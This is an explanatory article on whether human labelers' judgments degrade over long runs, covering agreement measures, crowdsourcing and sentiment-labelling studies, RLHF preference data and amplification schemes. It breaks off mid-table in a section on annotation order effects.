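# Quality Decline in Human Labelers over Long Runs of Repetitive Judgments

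## Repeated judgment work and the alignment schemes that rely on it

Machine learning systems learn much of what they do from examples that people have sorted, rated or labeled by hand. The people who do this work, called annotators or labelers, answer the same question about hundreds or thousands of texts or images in a row. Researchers have tried to measure whether annotators' judgments get worse over such a run. The answer matters to anyone who builds a dataset. It also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because some alignment proposals would answer one hard question by combining a very large number of small human judgments.

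Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, logged every label that three students, including a native speaker, gave to tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students worked through up to seven batches of 500 tweets, labeling each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate without seeing one another's choices. The median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training round to under 9 by the sixth batch. At those speeds, the time needed for a batch would fall from nearly three hours to about an hour and a quarter. The timing alone doesn't show whether the students had learned the task or had stopped reading so closely.

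Other projects hire crowdworkers, who find work through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and usually earn a small fee per task. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) is a survey of how this works. In many of these markets, the requester pays only after approving the result and may refuse to pay. A worker's approval rate also affects which jobs they can get, since requesters can restrict a job to people above a threshold such as 95%. Paying per task rewards speed, and the approval rate limits how careless a worker can be. Some people still try to earn as much as they can with as little time and effort as possible, and the survey's term for them is "spam workers".

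Requesters guard against poor labels in two main ways. They mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know, and stop or discard the work of anyone who gets too many wrong. They also give each item to several people and keep the majority label, as the Setswana project did when two of its three students agreed. Voting can raise accuracy, but the gain depends on whether the labelers' mistakes are independent. If three people each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

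### Four things a decline can mean

A supervisor who complains that the labels have got worse could have any of four complaints in mind:

- Accuracy has fallen, so more of the labels are wrong.
- The standard for a label has shifted. A message that counted as rude on Monday no longer counts on Friday. When such a change goes in one direction over time, the usual word for it is drift.
- Effort has fallen but the answers still pass. Giving an answer that is good enough for acceptance, instead of working out the best one, is satisficing.
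- Answers have become less repeatable. The same person, asked the same thing a minute later, is more likely to answer differently.

Each can happen without the others, as an invented example shows. Mara labels messages to customer service as rude or civil. In every hundred, 40 are plain insults, 40 are polite and 20 are merely blunt, and the answer key counts half of the blunt ones as rude. At the start of her run, Mara labels all 80 clear messages correctly. She also calls ten of the blunt ones rude, but only five of those are rude in the key, so she gets ten of the 20 right. That makes 90 correct labels out of 100.

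Now suppose the last hundred messages contain slang she has never seen. She mistakes ten insults for banter and ten pieces of banter for insults, and she would make the same mistakes if she saw the messages again. Her accuracy has dropped, although her standard, care and consistency haven't changed.

Or suppose the slang never appears, but she has come to regard bluntness as normal and labels all twenty blunt messages civil. She is still right on half of them, so her score is the same even though her standard has shifted.

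She might instead stop reading each message after the first line. If the first line happens to reveal the tone of every message in this batch, her labels stay the same. Or she might read everything as carefully as before but judge the blunt messages inconsistently, so that any of them could get either label.

| Mara's last hundred messages | Correct labels | Labels of "rude" | Same label a minute later | Reads to the end |
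|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the start | 90 | 50 | 100 | yes |
| Accuracy falls | 70 | 50 | 100 | yes |
| Standard shifts | 90 | 40 | 100 | yes |
| Effort falls | 90 | 50 | 100 | no |
| Repeatability falls | 90 on average | 50 on average | 90 on average | yes |

The numbers in the row for effort are identical to those in the row for no change. No check on the labels could separate the two until somebody writes a message that begins politely and ends with an insult. In the row for accuracy, the messages have changed but Mara hasn't. A project whose later batches happen to contain harder items will show the same pattern even if its annotators are as good as ever.

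In real work the four often occur together. For example, a person who skims will eventually make mistakes. But a method that measures one of the four can miss the rest, and much of the conflict between studies of long runs is easier to understand once you know which of them each study could have detected.

Content analysts use an older division, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes from Klaus Krippendorff's textbook. It separates stability (does one person label the same way over time?), reproducibility (do different people label the same way?) and accuracy (do the labels match a given standard?). It leaves out effort because it covers only the labels, not how people work. Stability also includes two of Mara's cases, a shifted standard and plain inconsistency. The usual test for stability is to give people some of the same items again, and if weeks have passed,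 a changed label could come from either.

### Agreement, self-agreement and kappa

Most projects have no answer key for most of their items. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that if the truth were available for every item, nobody would need annotators. So projects use inter-annotator agreement instead, which is how often different people give the same item the same label. For two people, this is the share of items on which their labels match.

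The raw share of matching labels overstates agreement because some labels match by chance. Two people answering a yes/no question by coin toss would agree half the time. Kappa is a family of measures that correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The measures use different definitions of chance agreement.

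The simplest version, which Abdulmumin and colleagues use throughout, is Randolph's free-marginal kappa. It treats chance as picking each of the *k* available labels with equal probability. Two random pickers both land on any particular label with probability 1/*k* × 1/*k*, and there are *k* labels, so they agree with probability 1/*k*:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case with two annotators who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 of them, both choose "request" for 50, and they differ on the other 30. Observed agreement is 0.7, there are two labels, and so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. (They give the formula under an older name, *S*.) With three or more annotators, observed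 agreement becomes the share of agreeing pairs. An item on which all three agree scores 1, and an item with a two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three possible pairs matches.

Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label. On the 100 utterances it is about 0.35, close to the result from Randolph's formula, but the two can differ widely when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio also consider a collection in which 95% of the utterances are statements. Two people who each say "statement" 95% of the time, regardless of the utterance, will agree on 90.5% of items. An observed agreement of 90% is therefore slightly worse than chance under Cohen's kappa, while Randolph's formula gives 0.8. This matters when tracking quality over a long project, because Cohen's kappa can fall if later batches have a more lopsided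 mix of labels, even when the annotators agree as often as before.

Randolph's version avoids that problem, but adding labels that nobody uses raises its score, because each extra label lowers the assumed chance agreement. In the Setswana project, fewer than 3% of tweets ended up as mixed, indeterminate or in full three-way conflict, so in practice the students were choosing among three labels. An observed agreement of 0.7 gives a kappa of 0.55 with *k* = 3 and 0.63 with *k* = 5. A trend within one project is still valid because *k* stays fixed, but a comparison between projects may not be.

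Self-agreement, or intra-annotator agreement, measures how often a person gives the same item the same label on two occasions. It uses the same formulas as agreement between two people, with the two occasions in place of the two people. It is the natural measure for studying long runs, but *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) found that language researchers rarely if ever report it. Annotators can be consistent with themselves and still apply different standards from one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated on a five-point scale how alike two AI-written responses were. On similarity of meaning, their agreement with one another was only 0.33 by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Yet their own ratings stayed highly stable when the same pairs came back after a substantial delay in reversed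 order.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose Mara has two colleagues, and over the months all three come to regard blunt messages as civil, and then ten of the milder insults as well. They now agree on every label, so kappa is 1, but 20 of every 100 labels are wrong, twice as many as when Mara started. A majority vote doesn't correct these mistakes because all three judges make them. Mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors, and they remove the independence that the figure of 0.896 depended on. In the extreme case, where three judges are each right 80% of the time and fail on exactly the same items, the majority is also right 80% of the time, no more often than one judge alone.

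People who share instructions, material and working conditions have many chances to make the same mistakes. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people from annotation teams, warn that annotators can agree with one another while misreading a concept in the same way. In measurement theory, agreement is evidence that a measurement is reliable (repeating it would give the same result), but it doesn't establish that the measurement is valid (it measures the right thing). Artstein and Poesio accept that disagreement shows somebody is wrong or the labelling scheme doesn't suit the data, but they argue that agreement doesn't show the labels are right, since two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be mistaken.

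Gold questions help here only to the extent that they resemble the items being mislabeled. If Mara's supervisor based them on the crudest insults and the friendliest thank-you notes, all three annotators would still answer them all correctly.

A fall in agreement is just as easy to misread. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators marked, over several rounds, whether items showed stigma. In the third round they agreed on only 39% of items, compared with 66% across all rounds. A new annotator had joined in that round, and their chance-corrected agreement with the two continuing annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11. A chart of agreement by round would have looked like a decline in quality even if no one's work had got worse.

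### Factored cognition, HCH and iterated amplification

Some tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a huge computer network, are too large for one person to perform or even judge. Training an AI system on them is difficult because nobody can supply the right answers to learn from. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes building those answers from the answers to easier questions. In the paper's example, a person can't reliably compare two designs for a public transit system at a glance, but can ask which is more useful, what each would cost and what might go wrong, and can split each of those questions again.

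The method, iterated amplification, involves a person H and a model X, and it runs in a loop:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help. X answers it. After a fixed number of such exchanges H writes an answer to the original question.
2. X trains on the results, so that it learns to produce in one go what H produced with the help of several copies of X.
3. H starts again with the improved X.

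At first X's answers are useless, so H works without help. X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer these too. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's decisions (which subquestion to ask, how to combine the replies) and generates most of the training data. No one ever compares the results with an outside measure of success, so X learns whatever standard H applies. Christiano and colleagues are explicit that the objective exists only in the way H coordinates the copies of X, including the value judgments H makes when combining answers.

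HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's idealised version. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on down an infinite tree. Nobody could build an infinite tree, but HCH serves as a target that a trained system might approximate.

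The research organisation Ought coined the term factored cognition for breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the tree contains 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 quarter-hours, or roughly 2,500 hours of human thought. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* suggests tasks such as judging whether two sentences imply a third, or naming one way in which the first step of a plan could fail. It is an open question whether enough of these tasks can add up to an answer of any desired quality, and Ought went on to test this with human participants.

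Ought treats the human worker as a stateless function that takes in a string of text, returns another and carries nothing over to the next call. It also assumes that workers are well motivated, share the same background knowledge, and are each available for about 15 minutes and never return. Ought presents these assumptions as deliberate simplifications and admits that real workers differ. The assumptions remove nearly everything that could go wrong over a long run, since motivated workers don't cut corners and have little time to drift in 15 minutes.

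Christiano and colleagues didn't test this in their experiments, because they used a hand-coded algorithm in place of H, and an algorithm applies the same rules on every call. It had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions, depending on the task, and the researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more. If people made 24,000 decisions, one per visit, Ought's condition that nobody returns would require 24,000 people. With only 24 people, each would have to answer 1,000 questions, as many as in two of the Setswana batches.

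## Records of labelling projects that ran for weeks or months

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed logs of about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The busiest 1% of workers on one job had each put in the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days. The quality of work showed almost no change over time, though the researchers had expected it to decline as people tired. In a Setswana labelling project that lasted about ten weeks, Abdulmumin and colleagues saw agreement among three students, measured by kappa, fall from 0.92 to 0.60.

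These results conflict less than they seem to, because one team measured accuracy on questions with fairly obvious answers and the other measured agreement on questions where the line between answers was unclear. Both records also have gaps that affect how the numbers can be interpreted.

### Nine million annotations, almost no change

The Mechanical Turk logs come from the making of Visual Genome, a large collection of images with written descriptions. Workers in the United States, earning about $6 an hour, did three jobs:

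- describing parts of an image in short phrases (5.4 million phrases from 2,674 workers over nine months)
- writing questions about an image, with answers (about 830,000 pairs from 2,179 workers over three months)
- verifying, with a yes or no, that someone else's question and answer fitted the image (about 2.5 million votes from 3,913 workers over three months)

A phrase or a question-answer pair counted as correct if a majority of other workers accepted it. A verification vote counted as correct if it matched the majority of the three people who voted on that pair. Hata and colleagues then compared the start and end of each worker's time on a job, for everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks. (A task was a bundle of five to ten phrases, fourteen questions or fifty votes.)

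| Job | Workers with 100+ tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Verifying | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

Individual workers' accuracy changed by about three points, but some improved while others got worse, so the averages barely changed. Hata and colleagues call the overall drop insignificant. That may be slightly too strong for the describing job, where wrong phrases rose from 2.1 to 3.4 in every hundred. Given the spread they report in individual changes, a rise of that size across 657 people is probably more than chance, though it is still very small for a group whose median member had spent about 23 hours on the job.

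Workers' early accuracy also predicted their later accuracy well. Among people who wrote questions for at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone would perform like the average worker.

The time workers took for one verification fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, with no loss of accuracy. Hata and colleagues attribute the speed-up to practice. The logs have no times for the other two jobs.

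Their writing also became more repetitive. For each pair of consecutive tasks, the researchers calculated what share of the two-word sequences were distinct. The share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. That is a loss of about two distinct sequences per task in one job and three in the other, which hardly matters for most purposes.

A few people went much further and ended up writing sentences that would suit nearly any picture. Hata and colleagues class 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers as satisficing. They use a rough cut-off, counting a worker if their average diversity is as far below the mean as the most varied worker's is above it. Because the average covers all of a worker's tasks, the cut-off could miss somebody who wrote varied phrases for months and then settled into a formula.

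These workers' phrases were still true, but a phrase like "The sky is above the ground" passes a majority vote on most outdoor photographs, however little attention the writer paid to the particular photograph. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence that people didn't start writing false phrases, but much weaker evidence that they kept trying as hard.

### The workers who stayed

The 100-task minimum excludes most of the people who took part. It keeps about a quarter of the describers, 6% of the question writers and under 5% of the verifiers. Those who remain produced between two-thirds and 95% of the annotations, so the minimum is reasonable for judging the dataset's quality. It is a problem for studying how a long run affects a person, because staying was voluntary. Hata and colleagues themselves suggest that workers may have taken a break or left whenever they felt tired. If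 people quit as their work begins to worsen, the logs will contain very little of the decline.

Workers who perform poorly have another reason to leave, because requesters may reject their work. In a follow-up experiment, workers could see their score and needed 96% to be sure of payment, and 200 of 267 stopped after falling below 96%.

Departures like these can keep a crowd's average accuracy steady while everyone in it gets worse. For example, a project might start with ten workers, five of them 95% accurate and five 85% accurate, for an average of 90%. If each loses three points over three months and four of the weaker five leave, the six who remain average (5 × 92 + 82) / 6 = 90.3%. A project manager who tracks accuracy by month would see a slight improvement. Hata and colleagues avoid this problem by following the same people from start to finish, but their result still describes people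 who chose to stay.

The time scale can also hide a decline within each day. Because some people did 100 tasks and others thousands, the researchers express each worker's progress as a percentage of their "lifetime" on the job. The halfway point is task 100 for somebody who did 200 tasks and task 200 for somebody who did 400. Suppose that every worker begins each day at 95% accuracy, ends it at 85%, and recovers overnight. At any given percentage of a lifetime, some workers are starting their day and others are finishing it, so the average stays at 90% throughout. A flat line on this scale therefore rules out a slow decline over months, but not a drop in the last hour of every day.

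Majority votes seem to be a fairly reliable standard of truth, at least for the written work. Hata and colleagues checked 1,000 items by hand and matched the majority on 98.2% of them. Six months later, they sent 15,000 items to three new workers, and the new majority agreed with the old one 99.3% of the time. If the original workers had drifted together, the new ones should have disagreed with them more often.

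The verification job has no such outside check on the individual voter. The worker's own vote is presumably one of the three, so when the other two voters disagree with each other, the worker's vote decides the majority and counts as correct. If all three become careless in the same direction, their scores don't change.

### Declines within a sitting

Short declines within a longer improvement do occur elsewhere. In *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production*, Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues (2017) studied millions of answers on Stack Exchange, a group of websites where volunteers answer one another's questions. They treated a user's answers as one session until the user stopped for more than 100 minutes. In sessions of four answers, askers accepted about 36% of first answers and less than 33.5% of last answers. Answers also got about 20% shorter over a session.

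Answer quality rose over months and years, even though it declined within sessions. In sessions with a single answer, askers accepted 22% of answers from people in their first six months and 39% of those from veterans. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that people learned, but also that poor performers tended to drop out. An analysis of workers' whole tenure, like the one for Mechanical Turk, would not show the decline within sessions, and part of the rise could come from poor performers leaving.

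To check that the decline depended on real sessions, the researchers shuffled the time gaps between each user's answers but kept the answers in order, so that "sessions" began and ended at arbitrary places, and the decline disappeared. Singer, Ferrara and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit*, got the same result with about 40 million comments. After allowing for differences between users, each further comment in a session was about 2% shorter than the one before and drew about 6% fewer replies.

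Neither site is much like a labelling job. Volunteers pick what to respond to and may well start with the question they know most about, which would produce a decline without fatigue. Shuffling the sessions doesn't rule this out, because it breaks up that pattern too. The sessions are also very short, and 97% of those on Stack Exchange contain five answers or fewer.

There is little evidence from labelling itself. For CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for small photographs, 2,571 crowdworkers each labelled 200 images in sequence, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) picks out three of them for their changing accuracy, including one who was almost perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. But the researchers were looking for examples of drift, and among 2,571 people a few would produce such a curve by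 chance, so these cases don't show how common the pattern is.

More demanding work may tire people sooner. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators looked for arguments with an unstated part. Most found more than two hours a day "excruciating", and they consistently reported that their capacity and the quality of their work dropped after that point. Nobody measured this, and a record like Hata and colleagues' wouldn't have shown such a drop, because it doesn't separate a worker's third hour in a day from the first.

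### Three students and a falling kappa

In the Setswana project, kappa was 0.92 in the first batch and still 0.82 in the fourth, but it dropped to 0.64 in the fifth and ended at 0.60 in the seventh. Under the kappa formula for five labels, this means two students chose the same label for about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on the usual scale, so reporting only this figure would have hidden the decline.

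The students disagreed mostly about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. When Abdulmumin and colleagues compared the students' labels in pairs, they found 1,448 disagreements of this kind, against 420 between positive and neutral. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral and an explicit judgment was negative. Political comment in Setswana is often indirect or ironic, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

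The researchers tested several explanations for the fall in kappa. Speed doesn't seem to explain it, even though the students had more than doubled their pace. Tweets on which all three agreed took nearly the same time to label as tweets on which they split. The largest speed-up also came between the first and second batches, while kappa was stable, and kappa fell most sharply after the pace had levelled off.

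The tweets also didn't get harder in any way the researchers could measure. Kappa was about the same for short and long tweets (0.77 and 0.73 at the extremes), and it was about the same whether or not a language detector rated Setswana as the most likely language. But length and the detector's rating don't have much to do with irony, so the later batches may still have contained more borderline cases.

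Abdulmumin and colleagues found stronger hints in the order of the labels. Someone who stops thinking about each tweet may give the same label several times in a row, which they call "autopilot" labelling. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two batches. The rise was clear for two of the students and weaker for the third.

Run length also depends on how common each label is, even for a perfectly careful annotator. In the finished dataset about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets arrive in random order, the chance that two neighbours share a label is

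$$0.15^2 + 0.42^2 + 0.43^2 \approx 0.38$$

A run ends whenever the next label differs, so the average run is 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.6. With 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.85. A change in the mix of labels could therefore produce an increase as large as the one in the Setswana project.

All three students saw the same tweets, so a change in the tweets should have lengthened everyone's runs. The uneven increase suggests that something changed in two of the students. They might have been labelling with little attention. They might equally have read every tweet with care but started to call ironic complaints neutral, which would also lengthen their runs and lower agreement. The logs are consistent with both less effort and a shifted standard, the two explanations considered for Mara, the imaginary annotator.

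### Were the students working separately?

The strongest pattern in the Setswana logs involves the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that labelling at the same time is the strongest predictor of agreement. They suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly, while the energy and interpretations of people who label it weeks apart have had time to diverge.

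The gaps grew as the project went on, from an average of under a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh, as coursework and tests pushed the students' schedules apart. Tweets with long gaps therefore usually came from late in the project, when the students had already labelled thousands, so either the gap or the long run could have lowered agreement. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would help separate the two, but the paper doesn't do this. The gap categories alone can't explain everything, since the fifth and seventh batches scored slightly below 0.65, the average for all tweets with a gap of over a day. But gaps of three weeks might lower agreement more than gaps of two days.

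The 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another are also odd, because the paper describes their work as independent. At 9 to 20 seconds a tweet, the students had to stay within about three to seven tweets of each other. People who work separately soon drift further apart than that. Suppose two students start together and work at the same average speed, but the time each takes varies from tweet to tweet by about 10 seconds. After *n* tweets they will typically be 10 × √(2*n*) seconds apart. That gap reaches a minute after 18 tweets and passes two minutes before the hundredth.

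Only 120 tweets have gaps of between one minute and one hour. There would probably be many more if the students had only started together and then worked at different speeds. Three people going through the list together, in one room or on a call, would produce this pattern of very short gaps and few medium ones. They could also easily discuss the difficult tweets, which might explain the kappa of 0.98, a remarkably high figure for a task in which the boundary between negative and neutral is supposed to be unclear.

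The timing suggests that the students conferred, but nobody has reported that they did. Randolph's kappa can be averaged over tweets, so it can be recalculated without those 901, which lowers the project's value from 0.76 to about 0.68. If most of them came from the early batches, as the short gaps there suggest, the starting value of 0.92 is a poor measure of how well the students agreed when working alone. Part of the fall to 0.60 would then have come from the students no longer working together, and the decline in anyone's judgment would be much smaller than 32 points.

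It would also undercut the paper's main recommendation, to have annotators finish each batch within a short window or even label in shared live sessions. That would probably raise kappa. But if kappa rises because annotators talk to each other, their labels are less independent, and a majority vote among them is weaker evidence that a label is correct.

Agreement fell in a larger project of the same kind. In *NaijaSenti* (Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues, 2022), three native speakers per language labelled tweets in four Nigerian languages. The paper charts agreement for three of the languages over 30 batches of 1,000 tweets. The researchers expected agreement to rise with experience, but it fell overall, even though the annotators met after each batch to discuss the tweets that all three had labelled differently. The decline was smallest in Igbo, and kappa stayed at or above 0.5 only in Yorùbá.

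That makes it harder to dismiss the Setswana decline as an accident of three students' timetables. The support isn't fully independent, because Muhammad and Abdulmumin worked on both projects and used the same labelling tool. The team also kept revising the guidelines, so the instructions for the thirtieth batch differed slightly from those for the first. They used Fleiss' kappa, which, like Cohen's, is sensitive to the mix of labels in a batch.

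None of the tweet projects tracked accuracy over time, and Hata and colleagues didn't track agreement on borderline questions. A worker who has verified 10,000 pictures still knows whether a zebra has stripes, but workers can much more easily change their minds about whether a sarcastic tweet is negative.

### Preference labels for language models

Judging the answers of AI models leaves at least as much room for quality to decline. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some raters make these comparisons for a living, so records of their work would be the most relevant to anyone interested in alignment.

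No public record follows paid preference raters through a long run on fixed material, though some published work comes close. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in the most widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same answer twice, and timing information is often missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that outside researchers usually can't see how long a rater had been working, what they had just read or when they took breaks.

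*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the language model, describes more than a million comparisons of answers, collected in 14 weekly batches. Over time, raters called two answers nearly equal much more often and called one significantly better less often. Tired raters might do that, but during the same weeks Meta was also replacing the models that wrote the answers with better ones, adding new raters and collecting longer conversations. The report attributes the trend to the better models, since two good answers are harder to tell apart. This explanation is plausible, but the batch data can't confirm it.

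Exam boards use the term "severity drift" for the same problem, a change over time in how harshly a marker marks. If a marker's average falls in the third week, the marker may have become stricter or the scripts may have been worse. Including some scripts that already have an agreed mark can help distinguish these causes. Repeating a fixed set of answer pairs every week would provide the same check in preference labelling.

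*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers trained reward models on successive batches of preferences. A reward model trained on earlier batches predicted choices in later ones only 55–60% of the time for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, where guessing gives 50%. It's hard to tell whether the raters' standards moved, the conversations changed, or the preferences were noisy all along.

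Smaller projects sometimes check for fatigue by looking at pace. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) plots how long each annotator spent on successive pairs, and its researchers kept the data of one very fast annotator partly because that person's pace stayed steady. This check should be used with care, because in the Setswana project pace was already steady when agreement fell most sharply.

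The best evidence of changing standards comes from volunteers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) follows votes on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For more than a year, voters rejected both answers more and more often. Among voter identifiers active for at least a month, the rejection rate rose by about 1.9 points a month, and measured changes in the prompts or the website didn't explain the increase.

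It seems more likely that voters had got used to better models and raised their standard than that they were tired. Allowing for how many votes each identifier had already cast reduced the monthly rise only to 1.5 points. New arrivals in later months were also harsher from their first recorded vote, before voting could have tired them. Voters could still tell which answer was better. In 2024, when they did choose between the two answers, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start.

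That also explains why another analysis of the same website found no drift. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares the first 50 and last 50 votes for each pair of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and finds very similar winning margins (a rank correlation of 0.93). But a vote that both answers are bad isn't decisive, so the analysis leaves out the votes in which the change took place. This kind of drift is a risk when labelers judge whether an answer is good enough, though the risk may be fairly small when they only choose the better of two answers.

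We can still only guess whether paid raters drift for other reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who spend long periods with distressing material may come to prefer comforting, validating answers. They have no direct evidence of this, but they show that if a fifth of the labels came from raters in that state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference would move by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. A company with timestamps and rater identities could look for such a shift in its own logs by checking whether choices change with time on task when the topic, models and instructions are held constant.

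## Experiments on the order in which items are judged

In the Setswana project, the students may have agreed less on the later tweets because those tweets were harder. An experimenter can deal with this problem by randomizing the order of the items.

Suppose 20 of Mara's 100 messages are the blunt ones she finds hard. After a thorough shuffle, each is as likely to land in the first half as in the second, so each half will contain 10 on average. If Mara then does worse in the second half, harder messages are a less likely reason, but still a possible one, because a single shuffle can easily put 12 or 13 of the blunt messages in the same half.

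Shuffling works much better if each annotator gets a different order. A given message then comes early for some people and late for others, so the experimenter can compare the labels it received in both positions. If everyone works through the same shuffled list, a blunt message in 90th place comes 90th for all of them. Hiring more annotators doesn't help, because they all get the same uneven list. Many labelling projects still use shared lists, including the ones behind the two main studies of order in labelling.

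### The position effect

A position effect is a change in an item's label caused by how early or late the item appears in its batch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked for one in 3,000 English-language tweets, randomly divided into 60 batches of 50. The 908 annotators were Americans from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for online studies. Each labeled the tweets in one batch for whether they contained hate speech (roughly, an attack on a group or its members) and whether they contained offensive language. About fifteen people labeled each batch, producing 44,550 usable labels of each kind.

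To these labels the researchers fitted a straight line:

$$P(\text{tweet gets the label}) = a + b \times \text{position}$$

The slope *b* was −0.00057 for hate speech and −0.00090 for offensive language. The fiftieth tweet comes 49 steps after the first, so it was 2.8 percentage points less likely to be called hateful (49 × 0.00057 = 0.028). The same calculation gives 4.4 points for offensive language. Beck and colleagues report 4.5, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

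These changes are small, given that annotators called about 30% of the tweets hateful and 56% offensive over the whole experiment. The average shortfall over a batch is half the final one, or 2.2 points for offensive language, so the typical annotator gave about one fewer "offensive" label in 50 tweets than they would have at their starting rate. The line can't be extended much further, because over a batch of 500 tweets it would give a fall of 45 points, and nobody has evidence of a fall that large.

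### Fewer observations than labels

The slopes look very reliable. Their published standard errors, which estimate how much a slope would typically vary by chance, are 0.00015 and 0.00016. The slope for hate speech is nearly four times its standard error, and the slope for offensive language is more than five times its own. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about two times.

But each tweet kept the same position for all fifteen of its annotators. If the tweet in 50th place is mild, all fifteen have a reason to call it inoffensive, so their labels provide much less evidence about the effect of 50th place than fifteen independent labels would. The experiment has only 60 different tweets at each position, one from each batch.

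The published standard errors make no visible allowance for this. If all 44,550 labels were independent, the standard error for offensive language would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44}}{14.4 \times \sqrt{44{,}550}} \approx 0.00016$$

where 14.4 is the standard deviation of the positions 1 to 50. That is the published figure. The same calculation for hate speech gives 0.00015, which also matches.

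A standard correction divides the number of labels by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of labels per tweet and ρ is the correlation between two people's labels for the same tweet. Nobody has published ρ for this experiment, but 0.4 is a reasonable guess. With *m* = 15, the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.4 = 6.6, so the 44,550 labels are equivalent to about 6,750 independent ones. The standard errors grow by the square root of 6.6, or about 2.6. The slope for offensive language is then 2.2 times its standard error, so the decline in "offensive" labels is still barely statistically significant. The slope for hate speech is only 1.5 times its standard error, so the decline in "hateful" labels could easily be due to chance.

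Beck and colleagues reran the analysis with controls for the annotator, the batch and the layout of the questions, and the slopes hardly changed. However, no statistical control can compare a tweet with itself in a different position, because each tweet had only one position. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed order limits their conclusions and that a failure of the randomisation might have produced the downward slopes.

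### The same tweets, fifty judgments later

The same data allow a better check. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had collected the labels for *Annotation Sensitivity* to test whether question layout affects the answers. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts.

| Layout | Called hateful | Called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
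| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
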